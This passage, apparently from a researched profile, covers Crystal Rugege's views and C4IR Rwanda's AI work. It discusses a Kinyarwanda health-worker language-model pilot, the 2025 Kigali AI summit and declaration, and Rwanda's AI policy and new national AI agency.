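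Mugisha and Rugege may disagree less than this suggests. Mugisha wants binding duties for high-risk and physical AI, such as robots, and approves of Rwanda's decision to train people first. Rugege was speaking two years earlier, and she does not oppose binding law in general. Her centre helped shape Rwanda's data protection law, which came into force in 2023. She wanted that law to fit local conditions instead of copying Europe's, and to be "citizen-centered" and "innovation friendly".

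When Signé asked for one piece of advice to policymakers, Rugege gave three priorities: access to electricity and the internet, affordable connections and devices, and usable, useful applications designed for local languages and circumstances. She said that about 97% of Rwandans have access to broadband but that much work remains on adoption.

### Language models for community health workers

The project Rugege described in most detail applies the third priority to health care. Rwanda's community health workers, whom she calls the backbone of the health system, give basic care and refer serious cases to clinics. A language model could help them decide whom to refer, but the best models work much better in English than in Kinyarwanda.

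C4IR and Digital Umuganda built their translation system to bridge this gap, starting around late 2023 with support from the Gates Foundation. From Rugege's description, a consultation would go roughly as follows. The worker describes a case in Kinyarwanda, by voice or text. Software transcribes any speech and translates the text into English. A language model then gives advice, which the system translates back into Kinyarwanda and can read aloud.

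Each step can introduce errors. The software might transcribe a symptom wrongly or mistranslate a dose, even if the language model's answer is correct. Testing the language model only in English would miss these errors, so the whole chain needs testing.

In its first tests, the team used Rwandan doctors' decisions as the benchmark. This is a sensible standard, because local doctors know which diseases are common and what a rural clinic can treat. But doctors make mistakes and disagree with each other, and a model that always matched them would repeat their errors. Rugege did not explain in the interview how the team chose the cases or scored the answers.

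The second phase was a silent field trial. In such a trial, a model normally runs on real cases, but nobody treating the patient acts on its output. This lets researchers compare the model's advice with the health worker's actions without putting patients at risk. The partners were Digital Umuganda, the Rwanda Biomedical Center, the University of Birmingham and Rwanda's University of Global Health Equity.

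The trial aims to flag high-risk cases earlier and reduce unnecessary referrals, but these aims conflict. If five out of 100 patients are seriously ill, a model that refers everyone will catch all five but also send 95 people to an overstretched clinic unnecessarily. A model that refers nobody will avoid those unnecessary referrals but miss all five. Researchers therefore need to report both missed cases and unnecessary referrals.

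A silent trial cannot measure how health workers respond to the advice. They might follow a confident wrong answer or ignore a correct one. Even after a good result, the team would need a further trial in which workers see the output.

Rugege had no results to report in October 2024, when her team was still observing the outcomes of the first tests. She also described plans for a research platform with the Rwanda Biomedical Center. It would start with rules for governing health data, which the partners would try out on the datasets from the health-worker project.

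C4IR had worked on AI in health care before. Hearty reported that when the centre launched in 2022, it was running several pilots with private companies, including one on AI triage. The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme under the ICT ministry, now supports AI projects in health, education and agriculture. According to The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency*, the hub has about 25 billion Rwandan francs from partners including the Gates Foundation. Its health projects include digital tools, forecasts of demand for medical supplies, and AI-assisted diagnostics for maternal care. It is unclear whether the Kinyarwanda system is one of the digital tools.

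### The Kigali summit of April 2025

C4IR organised the Global AI Summit on Africa with Rwanda's ICT ministry and the World Economic Forum. More than 1,000 people attended the summit on 3 and 4 April 2025. Its theme was work for Africa's young population, which Rugege called the continent's greatest asset. In The New Times' *Africa must not be left behind, Kagame tells AI summit*, she asks for AI skills, investment and a policy environment that "safeguards their rights" while promoting growth.

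CIPESA, an organisation that works on technology policy in Africa, reports that she also said AI could unlock $2.9 trillion for Africa's economy by 2030, lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. She added that "this will not happen by chance". Six months earlier, in the Brookings interview, she had cited an estimate of $1.2 trillion by 2030.

Speakers at an independent webinar on the eve of the summit criticised the $2.9 trillion prediction, and there is reason to be sceptical. The New Times reports $2.9 trillion as Africa's total annual GDP after a 3% increase from AI, which would mean AI adds only about $85 billion a year. Rugege's broader point, that any gains depend on leadership and collective action, holds whichever version is right.

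At the end of the summit Rugege unveiled the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. According to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*, she said that it rests on principles such as sovereignty, inclusivity and diversity, and that AI must serve all African communities. She then went through its main commitments:

- AI education and research across the continent
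- open, secure and inclusive data governance
- affordable computing power for researchers and companies
- regional centres to help African AI businesses grow
- an Africa AI Fund, with an ambition to raise $60 billion
- more compatible rules between countries, so that data can cross borders
- support for an Africa AI Council

The declaration is a collective text, so it is better evidence of what African governments could agree on than of Rugege's personal views. *Rwanda’s AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (Nkurunziza, 2026) says that leaders from 54 African countries endorsed it. That figure may be unreliable, because it would include every African member of the UN and the same passage gets the year of the summit wrong.

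Safety was discussed in Kigali, but it was not the main subject. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the declaration's three aims, one of which is to make Africa a leader in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive AI adoption". Stephanie Ifayemi, who led a session on trust and safety, writes in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* that it dealt with how to balance international alignment with distinctive African needs. In her closing remarks, Rugege said she hoped participants would return to the next summit with progress to report on infrastructure, partnerships and growing companies.

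### How do her priorities compare with the report's?

Rugege has not publicly compared her priorities with those of the International AI Safety Report, so the comparison here is an outside interpretation.

They overlap most on reliability. The 2025 edition treats unreliable systems as a risk in their own right, and the health project was designed to measure how often a model gives bad advice in one setting. They also overlap on language. The 2025 edition warns that models are less accurate in languages with little training data, and Digital Umuganda's translation model is an attempt to work around this.

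Unequal access is a third shared concern. The 2025 edition deals mainly with why so few countries produce leading AI models, while Rugege talks more about whether people can afford AI and find it useful.

The 2026 edition still covers reliability and effects on jobs, but it drops the sections on bias and the research divide, which held much of the common ground on language and access. Rugege recognises that young people need to be prepared for a changing labour market, but in the interview and at the summit she presented AI mainly as an opportunity for African workers.

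She has no known position on several of the report's most serious risks. In the interview she did not discuss loss of human control over AI or the use of AI to make biological weapons, and press reports of her summit remarks mention neither. This does not mean she considers these risks unimportant. Signé's programme is about African economies, the summit was about work, and she may have raised frontier risks in her comments to the panel.

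Her case against strong regulation is indirectly relevant to them. Low adoption is a fairly good reason to wait when the harm would come from local use, but a much weaker one when the harm could start abroad. Rugege was explaining Rwanda's domestic policy and did not address harm from abroad.

### What has Rwanda done on AI safety?

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy in April 2023. The ICT ministry and the utilities regulator developed it, and the ministry says they had support from C4IR (Rugege's centre), a German development programme, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. *Rwanda’s AI strategy*, published by the World Economic Forum, credits C4IR with "a key role". Rugege is more specific, saying that the centre mainly studied the economic potential of AI and worked with the consultancy McKinsey on more than 30 possible uses in nine sectors.

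The policy's priorities fit that description. The mission on the cover of *The National AI Policy* (Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, 2023) begins with economic growth and ends with "responsible and inclusive AI". The minister, Paula Ingabire, has said that 70% of the policy is about skills. The policy also has five ethical principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand how a system reaches its results. Mugisha points out in allAfrica that these are policy commitments, not legal duties. The policy could not have cited the International AI Safety Report, which was announced seven months later at the UK government's summit.

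C4IR Rwanda has also advertised a three-year specialist post at the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, in an undated notice titled *Lead, Data Governance & AI Safety*. The notice probably dates from 2025 or later, since the hub's director took up his post in 2025. The specialist would assess and audit the hub's AI systems throughout their use, set standards for documenting models, check datasets for bias, and train staff. These duties are about making particular products safe and lawful, and have little to do with frontier risks. The closest link is a duty to follow global trends in AI safety and recommend changes to local practice. The International AI Safety Report would be an obvious source for that, but the notice does not mention it. It is unclear whether C4IR filled the post.

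The National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the Cabinet approved in June 2026, has "ethics and safety" in its mandate, along with research, skills, industry growth and international engagement. Safety does not seem to be the main reason for creating it. Ingabire told The New Times that the agency would address five problems, which were slow implementation, a need for investment, and shortages of usable data, computing power and talent. Mugisha doubts that the agency can force companies to comply, and wants an AI law that would give it enforcement powers. The press accounts of the agency's mandate do not mention the International AI Safety Report.

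Rugege has no known role in the agency. President Kagame appointed officials in October 2026 to run operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, but allAfrica's report of the appointments names no chief executive. The new head of operations, Olivier Twagirayezu, came from the AI Scaling Hub, where the safety lead was to report to the director. Ingabire has said that the agency will use C4IR's existing partnerships and projects, so Rugege may well work with it in her current job.
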